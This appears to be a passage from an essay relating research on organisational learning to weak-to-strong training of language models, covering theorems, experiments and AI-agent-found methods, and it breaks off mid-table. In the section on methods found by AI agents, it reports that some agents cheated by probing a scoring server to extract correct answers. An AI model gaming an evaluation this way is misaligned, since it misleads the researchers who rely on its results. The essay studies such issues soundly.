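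Szulanski's survey is good evidence that ability matters, but weaker evidence that motivation doesn't. The choice of cases probably made motivation look less important than it is, because he recruited companies that were keen to spread good practices, and units that refused to take part in a transfer don't appear in the data. His measure of absorptive capacity is also very broad, covering managerial competence and a clear division of roles as well as technical skill. People looking back on a transfer that went badly would probably give the recipient low marks for all of these.

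This work also differs from most of the cases considered so far because weaker parties were trying to learn from stronger ones: the unit that supplied a practice was supposed to be the best at it. When a stronger party learns from a weaker one, it will more often have the background knowledge to understand what the other offers. Motivation may then be the larger obstacle, as it seems to have been for many of the surgeons who avoided the robot.

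### How fast teaching destroys useful knowledge

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a simulation to show how an organisation can learn from members who, on average, know less than it does. The simulated world consists of 30 facts, each with the value +1 or −1. Each of the 50 members starts with a random set of beliefs and is equally likely to be right, wrong or without an opinion on any fact. The organisation has its own official beliefs, which March calls the code. These start out blank. Two things then happen in every round:

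1. Members learn from the code. If a member's belief about a fact differs from the code, the member adopts the code's version with probability $p_1$. Members ignore the code where it is blank.
2. The code learns from members, but only from those who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, it switches to their view with probability $1-(1-p_2)^k$, where $k$ is the number who disagree minus the number who agree.

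Suppose seven members know more than the code, and five of them disagree with it about some fact. Then $k$ is 3, and if $p_2$ is 0.5, the code switches with probability 87.5%.

Nobody in the simulation checks facts. The code improves only by copying better-informed members, whose mistakes it also copies, and members improve only by copying the code. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs and learning stops, even if some of those beliefs are wrong.

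March found that the organisation ended up with by far the most knowledge when the code learned quickly from members and members learned slowly from the code. Suppose the code is wrong about a fact, 20 members are right, and the code doesn't change for two rounds. If $p_1$ is 0.1, about 16 of them will still be right at the end. If $p_1$ is 0.9, the expected number is 0.2, so probably nobody will be. Once every member has adopted the code's wrong belief, the organisation can't recover the right one.

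Each member still does better by learning quickly, because the code is more accurate than the average member. March also simulated organisations that mixed fast and slow learners, and these ended up with more knowledge than organisations where everyone learned at the same average speed. The fast learners gained most of the benefit even though the slow learners contributed most of the useful disagreement, so people have no selfish reason to learn slowly, although their organisation is better off when some of them do.

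New recruits can also bring disagreement. In the simulation, they arrived with random beliefs, so they knew less on average than the people they replaced. Moderate staff turnover still made the code more accurate when members learned quickly from it, but turnover made the code less accurate when they learned slowly.

A recruit who knows little can still improve the code. Suppose the code is right about 24 of the 30 facts. A typical recruit is right about only ten, so the code learns nothing from them at first. But if $p_1$ is 0.9, the recruit gives up nearly all the beliefs that differ from the code's after one round. A typical recruit started with two right answers on the six facts that the code has wrong, and with 16 wrong or blank beliefs on the other 24. The recruit is now right about more facts than the code if they kept more of the two right answers than of the 16 bad ones, which has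 a probability of about 4%. With a turnover of 10%, five recruits join each round, so about one round in five produces such a recruit. The code can then pick up a right answer that everyone else had lost.

Turnover is particularly valuable when the world changes. March ran a version in which each fact had a 2% chance of flipping each round. Without turnover, the code became more accurate for a while and then fell back to chance, because members who all agreed had no way to notice that the facts had changed. With 10% turnover, it stayed moderately accurate.

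The recruits in this simulation are weaker than the organisation when they arrive, but the code learns from them only after they have absorbed most of what it contains and become slightly better. March also assumes that the organisation can tell which members know more than it does, whereas a real manager may see only a newcomer who disagrees with company policy. The simulation shows what firms could gain from less knowledgeable members if they recognised the right ones, but not how often they recognise them.

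### Rejecting and overrating outside ideas

Real teams also seem to close themselves off over time. Cohen and Levinthal cite research by Katz and Allen, who found that project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together. A shared specialism and jargon may partly explain this.

Cohen and Levinthal also describe what they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer understand why new developments matter, so it sees no reason to start again. Meanwhile, catching up becomes more expensive. When calculator makers switched from electromechanical parts to electronics, several firms left the industry. A locked-out firm may reject a good idea because it lacks the knowledge to see that the idea is good, not because it is arrogant or irrational.

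Menon and Pfeffer (2003), in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, used two case studies and a survey to show that managers can also make the opposite mistake, often valuing outsiders' knowledge more than their colleagues'. One reason is status, since a manager who adopts a colleague's idea may be helping a rival for promotion, while learning from another company carries no such risk. The other is scarcity, because an outside idea is harder to get hold of and so seems more special, whereas managers can examine a colleague's idea closely and find its faults.

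A firm may therefore pay consultants for something its own staff already know. Chicago Booth Review's *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* partly blames incentives that give employees too little credit for learning from each other. Menon and Pfeffer's research compares insiders with outsiders, not weaker sources with stronger ones, but it suggests a disadvantage for junior staff. Their seniors have easy access to their ideas and so can easily find flaws in them. The status explanation fits juniors less well, since they rarely compete with their seniors for the same promotion.

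### When some people lose by what the firm learns

Easterby-Smith and colleagues argue that research on absorptive capacity has neglected power. A new idea can threaten someone's job or standing, and that person may be able to block it. One of their case studies is WebCo, their name for a British internet company with about 200 employees. It took over ten companies in three years, mostly to get equipment and customers cheaply from technology firms in financial trouble.

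The fifth of these firms, Wizard, was closer to WebCo's size and turned out to be better at looking after existing customers. WebCo relied heavily on cold-calling new ones. Its training manager wanted to adopt Wizard's methods, but its sales manager defended direct selling and argued that good salespeople are driven mainly by money and being seen as the best.

Wizard is probably the closest case to a weaker teacher in these studies of firms. It had run into financial trouble, but it had a skill that its buyer lacked, so it was the stronger party on that skill. The training manager easily recognised what Wizard had to offer, and the conflict was over whether WebCo should use it.

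Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply buy absorptive capacity through hiring or acquisitions, because people must also know the firm's own routines and needs. WebCo brought in some of Wizard's best performers to spread their methods, and merged its direct sales and customer service staff. Several direct salespeople left, including the sales manager. WebCo used the same kind of integration team for its next five acquisitions, but senior managers came to doubt its value, and within a year the training manager had left too.

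## Mathematical results on training a strong model with weak labels

Unlike WebCo's managers, who could argue about whether to adopt Wizard's methods, a student in weak-to-strong training is rewarded only for matching its supervisor's labels and never sees the true labels. A student that matched its supervisor perfectly would be exactly as accurate as the supervisor, so it can only do better by disagreeing with some of those labels.

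### How an imperfect copy can beat the original

Suppose used cars of a certain make are worth $10,000 each, whether red or blue, and the two colours are equally common. A supervisor prices the red cars at $13,000 and the blue ones at $9,000. In thousands of dollars, its errors are 3 and −1, so its average squared error is 5. Because of its earlier training, the student cannot distinguish cars by colour, so it has to give them all the same price. The single price that best matches the supervisor's labels is $11,000, so the student's squared error is only 1.

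Now suppose the supervisor prices the red cars at $13,000 and the blue ones at $11,000. Its errors are the same size as before, but both prices are now too high. The best single price is $12,000, and the student's squared error is 4.

| Supervisor's prices (red, blue) | Supervisor's error | Student's price | Student's disagreement with the labels | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 9 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
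| 13, 11 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 4 |

The two supervisors are equally accurate, but one is a much better teacher for this student. In both rows, the student's error is the supervisor's error minus the student's disagreement with the labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this and called the disagreement the misfit:

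$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

All three quantities are average squared differences. The theorem allows the supervisor to make any kind of mistake, but it assumes three things about the student:

1. The functions it can learn form a convex set, which means that it can also learn any blend of two functions in the set.
2. The correct function is in that set.
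3. Training finds the function in the set that best matches the supervisor over all possible cases, not just over a sample.

The proof treats each function as a point, and the squared distance between two points as the average squared difference between the functions. Training takes the student to the permitted point nearest the supervisor. The truth and every point on the line between it and the student are also permitted. If the angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student wouldn't be at the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the squared distance from the supervisor to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

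The result can fail badly without convexity. Suppose every car is worth $10,000, the supervisor prices every car at $12,500, and the student can only choose between $10,000 and $14,000. The student chooses $14,000 because it is closer to the supervisor's price. With prices in thousands of dollars, the student's squared error is 16, compared with 6.25 for the supervisor. The other two assumptions matter less. Charikar and colleagues show that if the student can only approximate the truth, or sees only a sample of labels, the inequality still holds with extra error terms that shrink as the student and the sample improve.

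### Filtering out mistakes is not the same as learning

In the car example, the student learned a rough price level from its supervisor. It became better than the supervisor because it couldn't reproduce any difference between red and blue cars, and so didn't absorb some of the supervisor's mistakes. The improvement didn't come from recognising which labels were wrong or from learning something that the supervisor knew and the student didn't.

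The same limitation would filter out complementary knowledge. If red cars are worth $12,000 and blue ones $8,000, and a supervisor prices them all correctly, the student will still price every car at $10,000. The misfit is 4, as in the first example, but here all of it is accuracy lost by the student. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the student can represent the truth.

Charikar and colleagues saw this reversal in simulations. On 100 randomly generated tasks, the student's gain almost exactly equaled its misfit. When they swapped the roles of the two networks, the student did worse than its supervisor by about the amount of the misfit. The same thing happened without a swap when they pre-trained both networks on much less data, apparently because the larger network then learned the poorer representation. Developers can measure misfit without any correct answers, but they can't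 tell from it whether a student that disagrees with its supervisor is more accurate or less.

Misfit is still useful when developers have enough correct labels to measure the supervisors' errors. The researchers trained a large chemistry model on labels from eight smaller ones, and ranked the resulting students by supervisor's error minus misfit. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the top-ranked student was the most accurate, with an error of 1.07, compared with 1.12 to 1.24 for the others. All eight errors were above the limit given by the simple inequality (0.90 for the best student), probably in part because the large model couldn't represent the truth exactly.

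### Correcting labels from similar examples

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that students can also correct labels by treating similar examples alike. Suppose ten negative film reviews mean almost the same thing, and the supervisor labels eight of them negative and two positive. A student that has to give all ten the same answer will match more labels by answering "negative", so it gets all ten right. If the supervisor had labelled six of them positive, the student would get all ten wrong. A supervisor's mistakes therefore do least harm when they are scattered among similar examples with correct labels.

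Lang and colleagues turn this idea into two conditions. The student must be robust, meaning it gives most examples the same label as most of their neighbours, such as paraphrases. The data must also have a property called expansion, which measures how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the mislabelled ones. If expansion is $c$, any sizeable share of the correctly labelled examples neighbours at least $c$ times that share of the mislabelled ones.

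Suppose the supervisor mislabels a share $\alpha$ of a class, and a perfectly robust student disagrees with the labels on a share $d$. With some further technical conditions, the student's error on that class is at most

$$d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Without expansion, the student's error is only guaranteed to be at most $d + \alpha$, because the student might have kept all of the supervisor's mistakes and added $d$ of its own.

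The researchers tested this on film reviews, using a very crude rule as the supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words could reproduce this rule exactly by giving weight to those two words, and would learn nothing more. They therefore built the student on SentenceBERT, a language model that represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. These are the results on the reviews that the rule labelled, with the student's figures taken from the worst of five training runs:

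| | Rule's error | Expansion | Student's disagreement with the rule | Guaranteed maximum error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The guaranteed maximum comes from a tighter version of the formula. The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where expansion was weaker, even though it disagreed with the rule on up to 29% of them. On reviews that the rule couldn't label, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing. The test used one dataset and one very simple supervisor, and the researchers could only estimate expansion, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how common it is.

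*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this work by examining which examples make correction possible. It singles out those that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one, such as a review that uses the word "horrible" and is also subtly sarcastic. The supervisor labels the review correctly because of the word, and a student that can detect sarcasm learns that this kind of sarcasm goes with negative reviews. The student can then apply this to sarcastic reviews that don't contain the word. This is closer to learning than the car example, because the student ends up able to judge reviews that its supervisor could not.

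### Stopping early and using fewer labels

A student that can copy all of its supervisor's mistakes may still avoid many of them if its training stops early enough. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks with a fixed, random first layer, in which training adjusts only the final weights. The supervisor is a narrow network trained as well as possible on correct answers, and the student is an infinitely wide network trained on the supervisor's predictions. The student learns simple patterns faster than complicated ones. If the truth is fairly simple, the student can learn most of it before it learns most of the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited training, the student reproduces the supervisor exactly.

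They also calculate how large the gain can be in this model. If errors are scaled so that an untrained student, which answers 0 to everything, has an error of 1, then a supervisor with error $L$ can't produce a student with an error below $L^2$, even if training stops at the best time. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.01, and one with an error of 0.5 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.25. Since this student could reach an error of zero with correct labels, the performance gap recovered is at most $1 - L$, so the limit falls as the supervisor gets worse, from 90% in the first case to 50% in the second.

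Oliveira and Paquette derived these formulas as approximations for large networks, and the formulas closely matched simulations. Medvedev and colleagues had proved the same kind of limit in 2025. Students can come close to this limit when the truth consists of patterns that are all equally complex. When the truth mixes simple and complicated patterns, each pattern may need a different stopping time, and the gain can be smaller. The best stopping time also depends on how complicated the truth is, which a developer without correct answers may not know.

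A student can even beat its supervisor without being larger or stopping training early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) give the student and supervisor the same linear model and training rule, and run the training to completion. When the student has fewer of the supervisor's labels than adjustable weights, it can fit them perfectly in many ways, and the training rule picks the solution with the smallest weights. This solution leaves out part of what the supervisor learned. With too few labels the student misses too much of the truth, and with too many it picks up the supervisor's noise, so it beats the supervisor only within an intermediate range of label counts, or sometimes within two separate ranges.

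More data can therefore make the student worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect in language models, where training on more and more of a teacher's labels eventually removed the student's advantage. But extra labels help when the student has more features than the supervisor and fewer features than there are labels, because the limited number of features then does the filtering.

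Some of the gain may come from fixing a badly trained supervisor. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how quickly errors fall as the amount of data grows. With well-chosen settings, the student's error can fall faster than the supervisor's, even if the supervisor's error doesn't shrink at all. But this can't happen if the supervisor's settings were already optimal. When the student's error does fall faster, developers could have got some or all of the faster improvement by training the supervisor better.

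### Bringing out a hidden feature

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak labels might make concepts from pre-training more prominent. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how this could work. Each input is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and the feature that matters for the task is a single direction in that space. Through pre-training, the student has already narrowed this direction down to a much smaller set of $s$ dimensions. It then learns which direction it is from the labels of a small supervisor that specialises in the task.

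The number of examples the student needs grows as $s^{3/2}$ and, apart from logarithmic factors, doesn't depend on $d$. If $d$ is 10,000 and $s$ is 100, the student needs on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner without pre-training would need on the order of 10,000 or more.

Awano and Suzuki call this elicitation, but it lies somewhere between elicitation and learning, because the student already had approximate information about the right direction and got the rest from the supervisor's labels. The theorem also doesn't show that the student outperforms its supervisor at the task, because it guarantees that the student's direction is accurate only to within roughly the supervisor's own error.

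The student keeps its other abilities. The paper shows that ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers can erase features that resemble the one in training, while the weak-to-strong method preserves them. In the weak-to-strong method, the student generates inputs that are mostly about the task, and the algorithm transforms the supervisor's labels before using them. The researchers attribute the protection to these two choices, so it isn't a benefit of weak labels themselves. Fine-tuning on correct answers might be equally safe if it used the same inputs and transformation.

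### Choosing supervisors without correct answers

The most accurate supervisor does not always produce the most accurate student. Suppose another supervisor prices the red cars at $12,000 and the blue ones at $11,000, when both are worth $10,000. Its average squared error is 2.5, half that of the supervisors in the first example. But its student would price every car at $11,500, for a squared error of 2.25, compared with 1 for the student of the supervisor that priced the red cars at $13,000 and the blue ones at $9,000.

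*Accuracy Is Not Value* makes this general. For a student that finds the best fit using a fixed set of features,

$$\text{student's error} = \text{floor} + \text{inherited error}$$

The student's error is the sum of the floor, which is the error it would have after training on correct labels, and the inherited error, which is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. The student therefore improves on the supervisor only if it filters out more error than the floor adds. In the paper's cases where supervisors with an error of 5 produced students with errors of 3 and 6, the floor was 2 and the inherited errors were 1 and 4. The weights used to combine several supervisors should be based on their inherited errors. Bates and Granger's formula uses the full errors, so it can give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large mistakes the student would have filtered out.

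Nobody can tell from unlabelled data alone how much of a supervisor's error a student will inherit. The paper demonstrates this with a construction that also works for cars. Suppose a car's price, relative to the average, depends on whether it is electric or petrol, red or blue, and right- or left-hand drive. All combinations are equally common, and the student can't see which side the steering wheel is on. The table gives the effect of each feature in thousands of dollars, and the opposite feature has the opposite effect:

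| | Electric | Red | Right-hand drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Supervisor 2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| True prices in market A | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| True prices in market B | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The supervisors give the same labels in both markets, so their students also come out the same. However many unpriced cars a developer collects, nothing in the data will show which market they are from. Yet the best way to combine the supervisors' labels depends on it:

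| Labels used for training | Student's error in market A | Student's error in market B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 only | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| 5/8 supervisor 1, 3/8 supervisor 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Equal mix | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/8 supervisor 1, 5/8 supervisor 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Supervisor 2 only | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Without true prices, the safest choice is an equal mix, which carries a penalty of 0.25 in either market. A developer also can't tell whether training a student on supervisor 1 is worthwhile, because the misfit is 1 in both markets. The student does worse than the supervisor in market A, where the supervisor's error is 3.25, but better in market B, where the supervisor's error is 11.25.

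A few correct prices are enough to choose the weights, because the developer is missing only one number, the effect of being electric. To estimate it, the developer can multiply each known price by +1 if the car is electric and −1 if it runs on petrol, and take the average. The average will be close to +0.5 in market A and −0.5 in market B, and the developer can calculate the weights from it. With $n$ randomly chosen prices, the remaining error in the weights adds $1/n$ to the loss on average in this example, so 20 prices reduce the loss from 0.25 to an average of 0.05. In general, the number of missing quantities is at most one less than the number of supervisors, however many features the student has.

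But once developers have correct labels, they could train the student on those alone. In the car example, training directly on 20 correct prices would give an error of about 1.1, while the best use of the supervisors would give about 2.05, because both price red cars too high. *Accuracy Is Not Value* finds that weak supervisors are worth using when correct labels are few compared with the complexity of what the student has to learn and some mix of the supervisors comes close to the truth. Correct labels chosen at random may also miss rare cases.

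### Which assumptions fail for large language models

The convexity assumption holds when developers train only a model's last layer, but they often adjust weights throughout the model. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the misfit theorem to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training classifiers and language models. They note that the strong model's set of functions may not be convex in most practical cases, so they also prove a version for blends of several strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

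The linear theories may describe language models better than they seem to. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a language model behaves approximately like kernel regression, which is a linear model with fixed features. This makes the linear theories' results more plausible for light fine-tuning, but less so for long training that changes the features.

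A more serious difficulty is that a large language model can probably represent most of the mistakes that a smaller model or a person makes. It may even be able to learn to predict its supervisor's answers, right or wrong. The student that couldn't see colour couldn't copy its supervisor's mistakes about colour, but a large model may have no such limitation. Early stopping, limited data or other restraints on training would then have to keep it from copying its supervisor's mistakes.

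Many of these results also assume that the supervisor's errors come from its small size or from noise in its training. But people's errors often come from shared misconceptions, or from answers that are wrong but persuasive. These can lead raters to mislabel a whole group of similar examples in the same way. The group then has few correct labels to offset the mistakes, so a student could learn the misconception as easily as the truth.

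Most of the theorems also assume that the supervisor labels the same kinds of examples that the student will later be given. But people who supervise a system that outperforms them may be able to label only the easier questions. Lang and colleagues' student did reasonably well on reviews that its supervisor couldn't label, but only because those reviews resembled ones the supervisor could label. Hard questions may not resemble any of the easier ones.

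## Experiments that train strong models on weak models' labels

Whether a large language model actually copies a smaller model's mistakes when it trains on the smaller model's labels is a question for experiments.

### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pre-train as the smallest. They fine-tuned small models on correct answers to make supervisors, then trained larger models on the supervisors' labels for new examples.

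They tried three kinds of task. The first was 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move. The third was predicting which reply from ChatGPT people would prefer, which is how developers turn human ratings into a training signal for chatbots. Students nearly always outscored their supervisors, but the share of the performance gap they recovered varied widely:

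| Task | Performance gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Recovers less |
| Predicting people's preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | No clear benefit |

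The method therefore worked worst on the task closest to its intended use. In chess, the researchers got better results when the supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which then labelled examples for a still larger one, and so on up to the largest. This helped only a little on the yes-or-no questions and not at all on preferences.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that the students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student often agreed with its supervisor on noticeably more questions than the supervisor had answered correctly, so some of their shared answers must have been wrong.

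When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the yes-or-no questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points. The theory of early stopping predicts this pattern, but the researchers needed correct answers to find the peak, and a developer who relies on weak labels won't have them.

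Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that it may be hard for one pre-trained model to fit another's errors from a limited number of examples. This is encouraging for weak-to-strong training, but it may not hold for human supervisors. Large models are pre-trained on a vast amount of human writing, which may make human errors much easier for them to predict than a small model's errors.

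The researchers also reduced copying by adding a term to the training objective, the confidence loss, that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when that answer differs from the label. Suppose the student leans towards "yes" and the supervisor's label is "no". If the extra term carries 60% of the weight, training pushes the student towards a 60% probability of "yes", whereas the label alone would push it towards zero.

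The confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered on the yes-or-no questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. This makes sense because a student should keep its own answer only if it is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, and a student barely larger than its supervisor often won't be.

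### What the supervisor knew that the student didn't

Burns and colleagues expected weak labels to bring out knowledge the student already had, but in the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the supervisor also seemed to contribute some of its own. They paired four small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), with three larger ones of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the same yes-or-no tasks, using the confidence loss. These are the average accuracies over the 180 training runs:

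| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the correctly trained student got right | 89.2% |

Before training, the supervisor scored 4.1 points higher than the student, but the student had more potential. The experiment is more like a gifted newcomer learning from an experienced colleague of modest talent than an expert learning from a novice. After training, the student outscored its supervisor by 3.3 points and, on these averages, recovered a little under half of the performance gap.

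The last row gives a higher ceiling than the one Burns and colleagues used, which was the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. A supervisor may be right on questions that a student trained this way gets wrong. If the student could perfectly combine its own knowledge with the supervisor's, it would gain 14.1 points over its starting accuracy, compared with 11.2 from training on correct labels alone.

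The averages also show how common each kind of question was:

| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly trained student right | 76.3% | 10.0% |
| Correctly trained student wrong | 2.9% | 10.8% |

The student's 71.9% accuracy on the top-right group had to come from elicitation, and Goel and colleagues credit its 42.2% accuracy on the bottom-left group to the supervisor. Multiplying these rates by the group sizes gives about 7.2 points of accuracy from elicitation and 1.2 from the supervisor. These figures are rough, since the averages may weight the tasks differently, but they suggest that the supervisor's own knowledge contributed little.

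Both rates need a baseline. The student was already right on 75.1% of all questions before training, so it could probably answer many of those in the top right without the supervisor's labels. For the bottom left, a second training run on correct labels would show how much of the 42.2% is due to chance. If that run correctly answered 30% of the questions the first run got wrong, only about 12 percentage points would be attributable to the supervisor.

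Goel and colleagues also measured how far each pair's errors overlapped before training. Students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85 between overlap and gain. Much of this probably reflects accuracy, because a supervisor that is far ahead of its student will tend to make different mistakes and have more to teach. After the researchers adjusted for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35. Overlap then accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains, compared with 72% of the total before the adjustment. The adjusted link is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that different errors cause larger gains. To test that, researchers would need to make a model's errors less like another's without making the model worse, and nobody knows a reliable way to do this.

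### Models that make the same mistakes

If differences between models are useful, it matters whether models are becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from a public leaderboard, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes than their accuracy alone would explain. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. The models were all openly available and dated from early 2025 or before, so the study doesn't cover models released since.

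Shared mistakes also make errors harder to catch, because a judge that would make the same mistake is less likely to recognise it. In another of their experiments, nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after an adjustment for those models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and those of Meta's much larger Llama model correct 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

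*Corroborative Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training methods that pass knowledge between two models usually make them more alike, which leaves them less to teach each other. It gives the example of two systems that identify relations between things mentioned in a text. Their overall scores differ by only 0.2 points, yet each gets more than 600 examples right that the other gets wrong. Always picking the better answer would raise the higher score by more than seven points.

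Their own method trains two models side by side on correct labels, without either copying the other's answers. It uses held-out examples to test whether changes in one model's answers can be predicted from the other model's internal representations, and suppresses the changes that can't. Across 36 pairs drawn from 24 models, it did better on all six language tasks than training each model alone. Because it uses correct labels, it can't replace weak-to-strong training where there are none, but it shows that models can help each other without converging.

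### Methods found by AI agents

Most attempts to improve weak-to-strong training have tried to help the student better judge which labels to trust. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion, and the main task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies.

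Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days (800 hours of combined work) proposing and testing methods, which cost about $18,000. Their best method reached 0.97, nearly as good as training on correct labels.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could submit unlimited predictions to a server that returned the PGR, and so could tune their methods to the test questions. Some also cheated, for example by changing a single prediction and using the change in score to learn the correct answer. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

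Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code. The code score was about twice the best the researchers had achieved by hand. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

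One of the agents' methods shows clearly how a student can use its own judgement to correct a supervisor. It reached a PGR of 0.78 and works in four steps:

1. Before training, the student compares each pair of replies several times, with different prompts and with the replies in both orders. Its average leaning becomes a starting probability that reply A is better.
2. A small statistical model estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example. It takes into account the supervisor's confidence, the strength of the student's leaning, how much that leaning changes from prompt to prompt, and whether the two agree.
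3. Bayes' rule combines the student's starting probability with the supervisor's label.
4. The student trains on the combined probabilities. Its new predictions then take the place of its original leanings, and the method estimates the supervisor's reliability and the labels again. It does this twice.

No step uses known correct answers. The statistical model estimates the error rates that best explain the supervisor's labels, given the student's leanings. If the student clearly favours one reply on a certain kind of example and the supervisor often picks the other, the model will tend to estimate a high error rate for the supervisor on those examples. But when both make the same mistake, the model treats their agreement as evidence that the label is correct.

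Suppose the student gives reply A a probability $p$ of being better, the supervisor picks B, and the supervisor is right on examples like this one with probability $r$, whichever reply is better. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

| Student's probability for A | Supervisor's reliability | Combined probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 37% |
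| 70% | 55% | 66% |
| 52% | 55% | 47% |

The method keeps the supervisor's label in the first row, where the supervisor is reliable enough, and reverses it in the second, where it is not. It decides by combining an estimate of where the supervisor tends to be wrong with the student's own prediction. The senior analyst needed the same ability to recognize which labels to trust.

The third row shows why the method can fail. A student with almost no preference between answers leaves the labels mostly unchanged, even when the supervisor is unreliable. This is roughly what happened when Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They found that the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only for a one-letter answer, and they suspect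 that letting it reason first would have revealed stronger preferences.

According to Anthropic's summary, the production trial used the agents' "most effective method". Wen and colleagues identify this as the method above, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

Other methods the agents found also depend on the student's existing knowledge. One trains the student only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the student represents them, for instance because similar examples have the same label. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. The search doesn't identify which end of the pattern means "better", so at this step the method uses the supervisor's labels only to choose between the two ends, taking the one that agrees with most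 of the labels.

### Learning from the difference between two weak models

A strong model trained to imitate a weaker model's answers may get worse. But if it has answers from two weak models, one better than the other, it can learn from the direction in which they differ. Suppose a house is worth $100,000 and a good valuer estimates $95,000. Two poor valuers estimate $80,000 and $70,000, and the good valuer knows only that the first is usually closer. Moving towards either figure would make the good valuer's estimate less accurate. But the better of the two poor valuers gave the higher figure, which suggests that the good valuer should raise the estimate.

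Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, applied this idea to language models. They used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make one more likely relative to the other. Their student was a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took one response from a small model and one from an even smaller model of the same family, and trained the student to prefer the former. No one checked which response was actually better. These are average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills:

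| Preferred model over rejected model | Their own scores | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 57.2 |
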